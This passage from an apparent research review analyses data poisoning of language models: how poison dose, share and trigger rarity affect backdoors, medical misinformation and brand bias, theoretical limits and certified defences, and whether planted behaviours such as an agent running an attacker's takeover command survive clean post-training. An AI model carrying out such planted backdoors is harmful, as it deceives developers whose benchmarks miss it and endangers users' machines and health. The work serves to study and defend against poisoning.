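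| 520,000 to 600,000 | 150M at 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3B at 0.001%: +11.2 |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65M at 0.1%: +18.6 | 709M at 0.01%: +17.6 |
| 5.2 to 6.0 million | 150M at 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3B at 0.01%: +18.7 |

The count predicts the shift fairly well. Within each row the rates differ tenfold, but the shifts differ by only 1 to 5 points. By comparison, raising the rate tenfold within a single model, from 0.001% to 0.01%, added between 6.5 and 11.3 points. The bottom two rows are weak evidence because all four results are near the ceiling, where any dose would give much the same result. The second row is the main exception, since the smaller model shifted almost five points more with only about 15% more poison. Dilution would produce a gap like this, but with 20 test questions per rivalry, the gap could also be partly noise.

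The models in each row also differ in size, by a factor of about 9 or 11, so we can't conclude that the count is what matters here too. As in the main comparison by Souly and colleagues, larger models may be easier to poison, which would hide any dilution by clean text.

The results are evidence against the simplest version of the share hypothesis, in which the share alone determines the effect at every model size. If that version were true, the 0.001% row would be flat. The results are much weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer trained the same model on ten times as much clean text with the same poison, because Graf and colleagues always increased model size and the amount of clean text together. They also don't report how much of the clean text compared the same companies, which the formula above requires.

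By similar arithmetic, even at the lowest dose each of the 40 training texts would recur about a dozen times for the smallest model and about 250 times for the largest.

### Medical misinformation

False medical claims compete with a large body of accurate text, and the harm from a wrong medical answer is easier to see than the harm from a slanted view of car makers. Alber and colleagues tested medical poisoning in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system whose researchers ran the study, the team wanted to know what risks arise when developers train medical models on unchecked web data.

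According to TechSpot, researchers first built training sets in which misinformation replaced 0.5% or 1% of the information on one of three medical topics. The models trained on these sets produced more misinformation on the chosen topic and more harmful content on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted. The researchers then lowered the share of misinformation to look for a level at which the harm disappeared.

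The best-known result comes from one of these lower doses. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as saying that they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. The 2,000 articles they used cost $5 to generate, and harmful content increased by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the measure as harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts, which are chosen to draw out bad answers. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer who relied on them would not have noticed the poisoning.

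The quoted 4.8% could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. A model that gave harmful answers 20% of the time would now do so about 21% of the time if the increase is relative, or almost 25% if it is in points. TechSpot also reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001% dose. That number is hard to interpret without the same figure for a clean model, which would also make some mistakes. The effect seems to be real but modest, and much weaker than the near-total control that a backdoor gives over triggered prompts.

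The 0.001% figure, often cited to show how little poison is enough, is a share of the whole training set. Vaccines are a small part of what people write about. If text on vaccines made up 0.1% of the training data, the poison would be about 1% of that text, and this may be the share that matters. TechSpot describes the 0.5% and 1% doses as shares of the information on a topic, so comparing them directly with the 0.001% figure could be badly misleading.

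The result also doesn't show what would happen at a larger scale, because the researchers lowered the percentage by using less misinformation, which lowered the count too. To have the same effect on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, an attacker would need 40,000 articles if the share matters, but still only 2,000 if the count does. Either number is cheap to write at $5 for 2,000 articles, so the extra work would mainly be in getting more articles into the training data.

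### Preference data

Researchers can also study the poisoned share in post-training, where the datasets are small enough to try many doses. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, added a trigger to some prompts in a preference dataset and rewrote the preferred answers to mention a particular name, such as Tesla. They then trained models on the data and counted how often the name came up when the trigger was present.

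For three models, they varied the poisoned share of the examples from 0.01% to 5%. They found what they call a log-linear relationship, in which f is the frequency of the name and r is the poisoned share:

log f = a × r + b

For Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and the name Tesla, a was 93.94 and b was −7.22. With natural logarithms, which agree with Phi-2's results elsewhere in the benchmark, this gives the following frequencies:

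| Poisoned share of examples | Fitted frequency of the name |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 0.19% |
| 3% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 8.0% |

The curve is almost flat at first and then climbs steeply. In all six published fits, a share of 0.01% raises the frequency of the name by less than 2% of its starting value. The large effects come at shares of 1% and above, which are high compared with the doses in the pretraining experiments. The equations therefore do not support Fu and colleagues' conclusion from the fits that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour.

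The equations are also unreliable at the upper end. Three of the six give a frequency above 100% when the poisoned share is 5%, which is impossible, so the true curve must flatten out. Because the dataset size was fixed, the count and the share rose together, and the same curve would have appeared if only the count mattered.

Another part of the benchmark is more informative about competition with clean data. Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers for the Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B, keeping the poisoned share at 3%. Mentions of Tesla rose by about 7 percentage points over a clean model when the trigger was a common polite word, and by almost 97 when it was a capitalised word unrelated to the conversation. Neither the count nor the share of poisoned examples can explain this difference, because both were the same.

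Fu and colleagues observe that triggers which fit badly with the surrounding text tend to work better. This would be expected if clean examples compete with poisoned ones. Polite words often appear in clean prompts where the preferred answer has no reason to mention Tesla, so most examples containing such a word train the model to ignore it. An out-of-place word appears in few clean examples, so there is less training to counteract the poison. But Fu and colleagues did not report how often each trigger occurred in the clean data, and an odd word may also be easier for a model to detect.

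### Dilution in memorisation

None of these experiments holds the model and the poison fixed while adding clean text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this with inserted text instead of poison in *Hubble*, a study of when models memorise private or copyrighted text. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, short biographies and questions from benchmark tests. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Together, the insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger.

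In nearly all of the tests, the 8B model remembered the inserted texts less well after 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion, even though the number of repeats was the same. The extra clean text weakened what the model had learned. Wei and colleagues recommend dilution to protect sensitive data.

They also say that the frequency of the text relative to the size of the dataset determines the risk. Their results clearly show that the count alone doesn't determine it, but two dataset sizes are too few to establish that only the share matters. Model size matters too, since the 8B model memorized more than the 1B model at every number of repeats.

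Forgetting may explain much of the dilution. If a text appears 16 times at random in 100 billion tokens, the model trains on about 6 billion tokens of other text between appearances. In 500 billion tokens, the gap is about 31 billion. Wei and colleagues also trained 1B models with all the insertions in one part of the run. When the insertions came in the first quarter, the finished model did not retain them. When they came in the last quarter, the model retained more than one trained with the same insertions spread throughout the run.

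*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) gives stronger evidence that the share matters. It describes models trained on a mixture of fact-dense biographies and other text. The models learned few of the facts when the share of biographies was below a critical level, and many more when it was above that level. The same kind of jump appeared in Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

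The number of training steps a model needed to learn the same amount from the biographies grew exponentially, or faster, as their share of the data fell. At low shares, longer training barely helped. If only the count mattered, halving the share would double the training needed, because the model would then have had the same number of exposures. A poisoning attack that followed the same pattern as the biographies would fail below some critical share, even if the attacker supplied a great many documents over a long run.

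### Does dilution conflict with the constant count?

These results conflict with a general rule that a fixed number of documents is always enough, but much less with the experiments behind that rule. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment, every poisoned document taught the same simple association, that gibberish follows the trigger, so 250 documents gave the model 250 examples of it. In the experiments on memorisation and data mixing, the models had to learn many separate passages or facts. A model with limited capacity may do better to use it on common text until the rare facts appear often enough to be worth learning, but a single association takes up hardly any capacity.

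The studies also measured different things. Wei and colleagues tracked how strongly a model remembered each text, so they could detect partial forgetting, while Souly and colleagues mostly tested whether a backdoor worked. When a model has seen many more poisoned examples than the minimum needed, clean text can considerably weaken what it learned from them before the backdoor stops working. The fine-tuning results from Souly and colleagues are consistent with this, since extra clean data mattered mainly when there were few poisoned examples.

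Larger models also remember text after fewer repeats, which would offset dilution whenever a developer increases model size and training data together. This could explain the constant count in Souly and colleagues' main comparison and the pattern in Graf and colleagues' results. It can't explain the runs with a fixed model size, where a fourfold change in the amount of clean text made little difference, whereas Wei and colleagues found clear dilution when they varied that amount fivefold. The remaining difference probably comes from what the models had to learn, but nobody has tested both kinds of learning in the same training run.

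The memorisation results are only a rough guide to attacks on a model's opinions or factual beliefs. Wei and colleagues found that models that had memorised benchmark questions mostly did no better on new questions from the same benchmark, whereas Graf and colleagues' poison changed the answers to questions that the models had not trained on. There may also be no other text that contradicts what a model memorises. The inserted biographies were of people who appeared nowhere else in the data, while a false claim about a vaccine has to outweigh accurate text that grows with every new crawl of the web. Dilution should therefore matter more for beliefs than for backdoors. A developer could check this by training one model size on increasing amounts of clean text about a subject while keeping the poison the same.

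## What does theory say about the smallest effective dose?

Experiments cover only the models and datasets that researchers have tested, so predictions about larger ones need a theory. Most theories of poisoning concern models far simpler than a language model. They still help with the dispute over whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data, because in a simple model researchers can work out exactly when clean data counteracts the poison.

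### How far a small dose moves a model

Suppose poison makes up a share e of the training examples. Training then minimises a weighted average of two losses, where a loss measures how badly the model predicts a set of examples:

L(θ) = (1 − e) × L_clean(θ) + e × L_poison(θ).

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters. Without poison, training would settle at θ₀, where the clean loss is lowest and its gradient is zero. Let g be the gradient of the poison loss at θ₀ minus the gradient of the clean loss there. If the parameters move a small distance d from θ₀, the clean loss develops a gradient of about H × d, where H is its curvature (how sharply it bends upwards around the minimum). The poisoned model comes to rest where the two pulls cancel:

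H × d + e × g ≈ 0, so d ≈ −e × H⁻¹ × g.

The parameters therefore move in proportion to the poison rate. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises by about ½ × dᵀHd, which is proportional to e².

The simplest case is estimating an average, with clean points that average 0, poison placed at 10, and a loss of half the squared distance to each point. The curvature is 1 and g is −10, so a poison rate of 0.1% moves the estimate by 0.01 and raises the clean loss by 0.00005. A rate of 1% moves the estimate by 0.1 and raises the clean loss by 0.005, a hundred times as much. The loss on the poisoned points falls from 50 to about 49.9 at the lower rate and 49.0 at the higher one. As the dose shrinks, the attacker's gain shrinks roughly in proportion, but the increase in clean loss shrinks with the square of the dose. This may partly explain why poisoned models tend to score normally on benchmarks.

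These formulas include the amount of poison only as a share of the training data, e. If a developer doubles the clean data and the poison stays the same, e roughly halves and so does the shift. The shift also depends on the inverse of the curvature. If the clean data barely constrains some combination of parameters, the curvature in that direction is close to zero, and a tiny dose can shift the model by a large amount.

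### Does the damage to clean performance follow the square?

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan measured this damage in real training runs. They pretrained models in the style of OLMo, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens of web text. The poison was chat-style exchanges in which a trigger came before random characters or French text. They inserted it at random positions until it reached the chosen share of tokens.

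For each poisoned model they trained a clean twin with the same architecture, number of tokens and training schedule, and tested both on clean text. Their measure was

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean twin) − 1,

so a Δ of 0.05 means that clean text is 5% more perplexing to the poisoned model. They used higher poison rates than most backdoor studies because they were interested in the overall loss of quality, and they did not measure whether the trigger worked.

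The damage Δ roughly followed a power law in the dose e, Δ ≈ C × e^a. The exponent a describes how quickly the damage falls as the dose shrinks. A tenfold cut in poison reduces the damage a hundredfold if a is 2, as the calculation above predicts, but only tenfold if a is 1. Halder and colleagues found exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed during training. The exponent started near 1, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. By the end of the planned training, larger models had a higher exponent and a higher C.

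These runs don't isolate the effect of model size. The smallest model trained on about 64 tokens per parameter, the 774-million-parameter model on about 21 and the largest on about 31. The exponent depends on how far training has gone, so some of the difference between sizes could come from these unequal amounts of training per parameter.

Halder and colleagues then proved that the square law holds for a wide class of problems. The proof requires the losses to be smooth enough that a power series describes each of them exactly near θ₀, and it requires the clean loss to curve upwards in every direction. Under these conditions the damage can contain only whole-number powers of e, and the term in e is zero because the clean model minimises the clean loss. If the true exponent is fractional, then at least one of the conditions fails.

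The simplest way this could happen is that training stops before the model reaches the minimum of the clean loss. The loss then still has a slope at that point, so the damage takes the form A × e + B × e². Over a limited range of doses, such a curve can look like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues considered the linear term but don't think it explains the exponents of the larger models.

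### Heavy tails and fractional exponents

Their own explanation assumes that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information in the data. In their solvable model, the chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q). With q = 4, one example in 10,000 is more than ten times the minimum size, and a lower q makes extreme examples more common. The learner clips examples at some level τ, then fits a linear regression. Raising τ preserves more information from rare clean examples but also gives the poison more influence. The best τ rises as the poison rate falls, which produces a fractional exponent.

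The exponent also depends on how much clean data there is for each parameter. Suppose first that the numbers of parameters and examples grow in a fixed ratio, so each parameter sees only a handful of clean examples. A single poisoned example can then drag its parameter far off, by an amount of order τ, and e determines only how many parameters suffer this. Leaving out constants, the damage is

τ^(−q) + e × τ².

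The best clipping level makes the two terms about equal, which gives τ ≈ e^(−1/(q+2)) and damage proportional to e^(q/(q+2)).

With ample data, every parameter sees many clean and many poisoned examples. The poison is then only a small part of each average, and the damage becomes

(τ^(−(q−1)) + e × τ)².

Balancing the terms again gives damage proportional to e^(2−2/q). The table shows both exponents and how much a tenfold cut in the poison rate reduces the damage.

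| q | Exponent, fixed ratio | Damage falls by a factor of | Exponent, ample data | Damage falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 63 |

At q = 4, removing 90% of the poison would remove about 97% of the damage for a developer with ample data, but only about 78% for one with just a few clean examples per parameter. For extremely heavy tails, with q below about 1.24, the order reverses. Halder and colleagues' simulations of the regression model matched both exponents.

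The link to language models is much less certain. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like clipping. In time T near the end of training, a model covers a fraction 1 − exp(−λT) of the distance to its optimum along a direction with curvature λ. With T = 10, it covers almost all of the distance where λ = 1, but less than 10% where λ = 0.01. Longer training therefore lets the model learn more from rare clean examples, but it also lets the poison move the model further along the same flat (low-curvature) directions.

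To derive a power law from this, they have to assume that the loss is close to quadratic late in training, that very flat directions are common, and that the clean signal, the poison and the evaluation loss each spread over these directions in a particular way. They tested the second assumption on one model with 168 million parameters and found a heavy tail of flat directions, with an exponent of about 0.33. With that value and their neutral settings for everything they didn't measure, their formula gives a predicted damage exponent of about 1.14. They describe the account as a plausible mechanism, since several of the assumptions have no experimental support yet.

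The hardest assumption to accept is that training time grows as the poison rate shrinks. Their fractional exponent appears under this assumption, but their experiments compared different poison rates at the same training time. At a fixed training time, their formula contains only a term in e and a term in e², the same form as when training stops early. So an exponent between 1 and 2 in these experiments isn't good evidence for heavy tails. They also warn that the law may change at very small poison rates, so it would be unwise to extend it to the 0.00016% at which Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their largest model.

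### Why a rare trigger can escape dilution

In the regression model, poison does most harm to parameters that see few clean examples. A trigger that never appears in clean text is the extreme case. The following model, with a single adjustable weight, illustrates what happens then, though no real network is this simple. The probability of the planted behaviour is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(b + w × x))),

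where x is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The bias b stays fixed at −5, so without the trigger the model shows the behaviour 0.7% of the time. The weight w starts at 0, and each training document changes it by

0.1 × (y − p) × x,

where 0.1 is the step size and y is 1 if the document shows the planted behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.

Clean documents without the trigger have x = 0, so they don't change the weight w, no matter how many the developer adds. Each poisoned document raises w by 0.1 × (1 − p), which is almost 0.1 at first and shrinks as the model learns the behaviour. After about 60 poisoned documents, w reaches 5 and the trigger produces the behaviour half the time.

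| Poisoned documents | Probability of the planted behaviour after the trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 60 | 50% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 250 | 94% |

These counts depend on arbitrary choices, and halving the step size would double them. More importantly, the calculation doesn't use the size of the corpus.

Now suppose 2,250 clean documents also contain the trigger and continue normally. Each of them pushes w down by 0.1 × p. With 250 poisoned documents pushing up, the pushes balance when

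250 × (1 − p) = 2,250 × p,

which gives p = 10%, the poisoned share of the documents that contain the trigger. The model now matches frequencies, just as in the earlier calculation for questions that clean text also covers, and extra clean text dilutes the poison in the same way. Repeating the poison doesn't help unless it also raises the proportion.

The one-weight model leaves out several things that could make dilution by clean documents matter again. In a real network, the parameters that respond to a trigger also handle other text, so clean documents can change them even if they never contain the trigger. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Suppose decay removes one part in 100,000 per step in the one-weight model. If a poisoned document arrives every 1,000 steps, the weight loses about 1% between arrivals, and the probability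 of the planted behaviour levels off near 50%. If one arrives only every 10,000 steps, the weight never gets much above 1 and the probability stays at about 2%, however long training lasts.

Souly and colleagues found that the attack needs more poison when many poisoned sequences share a batch. The one-weight model also fails to predict this, because in it two poisoned documents in one batch push the weight about twice as far as one. They suggest, but haven't tested, that a network needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poison to learn the behaviour, so packing sequences together wastes some of them. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the updates, which might also explain the result.

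Flynn and Granziol (2025) analysed a richer model of triggers in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*. They used ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. Their attacker moves a fraction of one class of examples in a fixed direction and changes their labels. They derived exact formulas for the effect in very large datasets with many features, and showed that the model's weights line up with the attacker's direction. However, they express the dose as a fraction, and the fraction for a constant number of documents shrinks to zero as the dataset grows without limit. The formulas therefore can't directly describe the 250-document result.

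*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of the trigger during training while keeping it fixed at test time. In the paper's linear models, a stronger, more conspicuous training trigger could help the defender. Even in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, a full description of the dose therefore has to include the trigger's strength as well as the number of poisoned examples.

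### Which models can an attacker reach?

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, approached the problem from the other end. They fixed the parameters the attacker wants and asked how much poison it takes to produce them. They call a set of parameters w reachable if some choice of poisoned examples makes the total gradient at w zero, so that training has no reason to move away from it. With r poisoned examples for every clean one, the condition is

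clean gradient at w + r × poison gradient at w = 0,

where both gradients are averages over their own examples. The corresponding poison rate, by number of examples, is r ÷ (1 + r).

An arbitrarily small dose is enough if a single example can produce a gradient of any size, as it can when a model estimates an average. Given 1,000 clean points that average 0, one poisoned point at 1,001 moves the average to 1. Lu and colleagues show that the same is true of least-squares regression in general, provided the attacker can use any values.

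Logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes, behaves differently. However extreme a poisoned example is, it can push towards the attacker's parameters with only limited force. The attacker therefore needs at least

r = (w · clean gradient at w) ÷ 0.278,

or no minimum dose if this number is negative.

Suppose every clean example has the input 1 and the same label, and the attacker wants a weight of −1, which would give the correct label a probability of only 27%. The clean gradient at that weight is −0.731. Multiplying by the weight and dividing by 0.278 gives a threshold of about 2.6 poisoned examples per clean one. The attacker therefore needs about 2,600 poisoned examples against 1,000 clean ones, and about 26,000 against 10,000. With fewer, no set of poisoned examples can produce this model.

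This result is compatible with a constant count, because the share doesn't always matter. In the one-weight trigger model, clean text without the trigger has a gradient of zero at every value of w. The poison therefore has no clean gradient to cancel, and a suitable mix of triggered examples makes any weight reachable at any dose above zero. The threshold is large in the example above because all the clean data pushes the model away from the attacker's target. The definition also doesn't cover how long training takes to arrive at w, which depends on the count when the trigger is rare.

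For neural networks, Lu and colleagues could prove only that a dose above the threshold is necessary, not that it is enough. They tested the theory on image classifiers, with target parameters that would cut accuracy by between 20 and 71 percentage points. The thresholds came out at roughly 1 to 2.5 poisoned images per clean one, far beyond what most attackers could manage. (They used the formula for two classes because it predicted the results better. The bound they proved for ten classes is about four times lower.)

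A dose below this kind of threshold can still do harm. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the target parameters would have cut one network's accuracy by 21.7 points, and the threshold for reaching them was 1.29 poisoned images per clean one. With only 0.03 per clean image, or about 1,050 in total, the attack cut accuracy by 13.7 points. It missed the target parameters but found others that did much of the same damage. An attacker usually cares about the model's behaviour rather than its exact parameters, and many different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour.

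### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Thresholds for a particular training method leave open whether a better method could withstand more poison. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit that would apply to every method. For a given test input in a classification task, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can classify that input correctly with a given reliability. The conjecture is that if the training set has N examples, no defence can tolerate more than N ÷ n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Beyond that dose, the attacker could reduce the learner to guessing. The conjecture assumes a strong attacker who knows the distribution of clean data and can remove examples as well as add them.

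A quiz with 1,000 unrelated questions shows why this is plausible. Each training example gives the answer to one randomly chosen question, and a learner can learn an answer only by seeing it. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples to have a good chance of seeing any particular answer. In a training set of 100,000 examples, each question comes up about 100 times, so an attacker can control one answer by changing about 100 examples, which is N ÷ n. In a training set of a million, the attacker has to change about 1,000.

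Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for this kind of memorisation and for two other tasks, matching inputs to labels one to one and telling apart classes that form round clusters. They also gave a more general argument. Suppose two possible worlds require different answers, but their data differs in only one example in 1,000. A learner needs at least several hundred examples to tell them apart reliably. An attacker who changes 0.1% of the training set can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other, so no learner can tell which world it came from. When the distinguishing examples are rarer, the learner needs more clean data and the attacker needs to change a smaller share of the training set. The conjecture remains unproven outside the cases they proved.

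It also concerns one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that it can therefore overestimate the power of attacks meant to damage a model generally, because poison that changes one answer may not change another. In the quiz, changing every answer would require changing essentially the whole training set.

The conjecture limits how much poison the best possible defence could survive, and ordinary training may survive less. It is therefore compatible with the finding that 250 documents are enough at every scale, even though N ÷ n grows with the dataset. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the training sets were equivalent to about 7 million documents for the smallest model and 155 million for the largest, if all documents had the length of the poisoned ones. For 250 to be the lethal dose in both cases,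 n would have to rise from about 29,000 to about 620,000 documents. That makes little sense, because n depends on the task and not on how much data the developer has. More likely, ordinary training fails at a dose that a more robust method could tolerate, at least for the larger model.

Earlier theory also allows for such a method. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Gao and colleagues which suggests that a defence is possible whenever the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset, which includes the case where the number is constant. They also cite a proof that an attacker can succeed with a number of changes that grows roughly with the square root of the dataset's size, provided the attack already had some chance of succeeding without any poison. At that rate, a hundred times more data would require about ten times more poison, so neither the count nor the share of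 poison would stay constant.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that a given prediction will not change as long as the number of poisoned examples is below some limit. Deep Partition Aggregation, the method Wang and colleagues analyse, splits the training data into separate groups, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Each added example goes into only one group, so it can corrupt only one vote. If 1,000 models vote 800 to 200, an attacker would have to change 300 votes even to force a tie.

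If the conjecture is true, this method is as good as any defence can be, up to a constant factor, provided the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from their small groups. Wang and colleagues tested this by using better data augmentation so that each model learned more from its share of the data. The number of poisoned examples the defence was certified to withstand doubled on CIFAR-10 and tripled on a set of traffic-sign images, with no loss of accuracy.

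Providing the guarantee can lower accuracy more than the attack would. Lu and colleagues attacked a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits by adding about 340 poisoned images, equal to 0.8% of the number of clean ones. The attack lowered accuracy by 2.25 points without the defence and by 1.29 points with 1,200 voting models. But the defence had already lowered accuracy on clean data from 98.04% to 94.65%, because each model was trained on so little data.

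For language models the same trade-off would be severe. To outvote 250 corrupted models, a developer would need at least 501 models in total, even if all the clean ones agreed. Split among 501 models, the 260 billion tokens of the largest run by Souly and colleagues come to about 520 million each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. The vote would also protect only one prediction at a time, such as the next token, so the majority would have to hold at every step of a long answer.

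Extra clean data does help this kind of defence, though. With 10 trillion tokens and the same 250 poisoned documents, each of the 501 models would get about 20 billion tokens, enough to train a model with a billion parameters. But the developer would have to run all 501 models to generate each token of output.

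## Does a planted behaviour survive later training on clean data?

A developer who can neither find the poison nor outweigh it with clean data may still hope that later training will remove its effect. The 250 documents planted a gibberish backdoor in models that had not yet had any post-training, so an amount of poison that changes a pretrained model may be too small to change the product people use.

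Later training can weaken a planted behaviour in two ways. Clean examples may contradict it directly, for example by training a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned to comply with them when it sees a trigger. Training on something unrelated may also change the weights that produce the behaviour. But a backdoor aimed at an assistant may have almost no visible effect until post-training, when fine-tuning teaches the model the format of a conversation.

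### Four behaviours after fine-tuning

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of that text, or 100 million tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations, including safe answers to harmful requests, and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, on the same datasets. They called an attack persistent if the finished model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

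| Planted behaviour | Trigger? | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the text of the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Persisted, most clearly in the larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product, or one false factual claim, over another | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

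A clever enough request can make even a clean model reveal its prompt, so Zhang and colleagues compared the trigger for the prompt-repeating attack with a handwritten request of that kind. The trigger did slightly worse than the handwritten request on the 604-million-parameter model and better on the larger ones.

It is unclear why the third attack failed. A safety classifier found the poisoned models no less safe than the clean ones, but the trigger still changed their answers, which often broke down into incoherent text with hints of unsafe content. Some link between the trigger and abnormal output had therefore survived the safety training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of the full OLMo dataset, may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether safety training would remove this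 backdoor from a more capable model.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had reported in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors could survive safety training. They planted theirs by fine-tuning a pretrained model on a large amount of malicious data, which an outsider posting text on the web can't do. The two results may differ because of how the researchers planted the backdoor, how strong the models were or which behaviour they planted, and neither experiment tests these factors separately.

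Zhang and colleagues also tested lower poison rates for the gibberish attack. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, which is one million tokens. That is as much text as about 600 documents from the later 250-document experiment, but Zhang's documents were far shorter, so there were probably thousands of them. They don't claim a clear effect at the lowest rate they tried, 0.0001%, which is as much text as about 60 of the later documents.

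This is the best evidence that a small dose of gibberish poison can affect a finished assistant, but it has gaps. The planned release of 105 model checkpoints covers seven poisoning settings, five model sizes and three training stages, enough for only one run of each combination. The largest model was also trained on only about 14 tokens per parameter, less than the Chinchilla-optimal amount.

### An agent that runs commands

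Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful behaviour and a longer clean training pipeline. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then put each model through clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for command-line work. The planted command would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

They tested two triggers. The ordinary-string trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type without the attacker doing anything. The rare-string trigger was an odd sequence of characters that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The table shows attack success after all the clean training, averaged over three runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

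| Trigger | Model | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary string | 4B | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

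Clean models put through the same pipeline never produced the command, so the poison must have caused these results. The ranges are wide, especially for the 1.7B model, whose three runs differed only in their random seeds, so a single run at that size could have shown either a modest problem or a severe one.

The ordinary-string trigger also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After SFT, the 4B model's Pass@32 was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on those that were in the documents. The model had learned a general pattern, which probably transfers to new conversations more easily than memorised examples.

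Clean fine-tuning made this backdoor show up more often. Before post-training, the 4B model's Pass@32 averaged 30.2%, but individual runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. After SFT, every run scored at least 83.8%. A developer who tested the weakest run before SFT would have found the command on about one triggered prompt in a hundred, compared with more than eight in ten afterwards. With the rare string, the average rose from 0.4% to 13.1%.

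DPO then had very little effect on the success rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it only in some cases. At 4B, Pass@32 with the ordinary string went from 92.0% after SFT to 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, it went from 13.1% to 13.8% and then 10.5%.

However, the two later stages, DPO and reinforcement learning, were a mild test. Based on the published settings, SFT made about 11,000 updates to the model's weights, while DPO made about 220, at a peak learning rate (which sets the size of each update) one-fortieth as high. Reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, repeated ten times. The backdoor's survival through SFT is therefore stronger evidence of durability than its survival through the later stages. Commercial developers may use much more preference training and reinforcement learning.

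### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

At a fixed dose, the form of the poison made more difference than anything else Hu and colleagues varied. In one set of runs, the poisoned documents demonstrated the behaviour in dialogues where a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. In the other set, which produced the results above, they stated as fact, in ordinary prose, that the trigger called for the command. For the 4B model and the ordinary string, the final Pass@32 was 92.7% with prose and 3.2% with dialogue. For the rare string, it was 10.5% with prose and 0.0% with dialogue.

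Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of responding, which thousands of clean conversations then overwrite, while a stated rule teaches the model something closer to a belief about what the trigger means. Clean examples of competent command-line work don't contradict that belief, so the model can still act on it later. Their explanation draws on earlier work in which a model trained on documents that only stated a fact behaved as if the fact were true. If models learned mainly by imitation, one would expect the dialogues to have the more lasting effect, because they look much more like the situation in which the agent will meet the trigger.

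This explanation is plausible but untested. The dialogue-trained 4B model had a Pass@32 of 0.0% with the ordinary string right after pretraining and 3.3% after SFT, so the experiment never shows a strong habit being lost. The demonstrations may instead have taught a behaviour tied to the chat formats in the poisoned documents, none of which matched the format of the finished agent. Testing the base model in those chat formats would help distinguish the two explanations. The prose documents were also somewhat more varied in style than the dialogues, which may have helped the model generalise.

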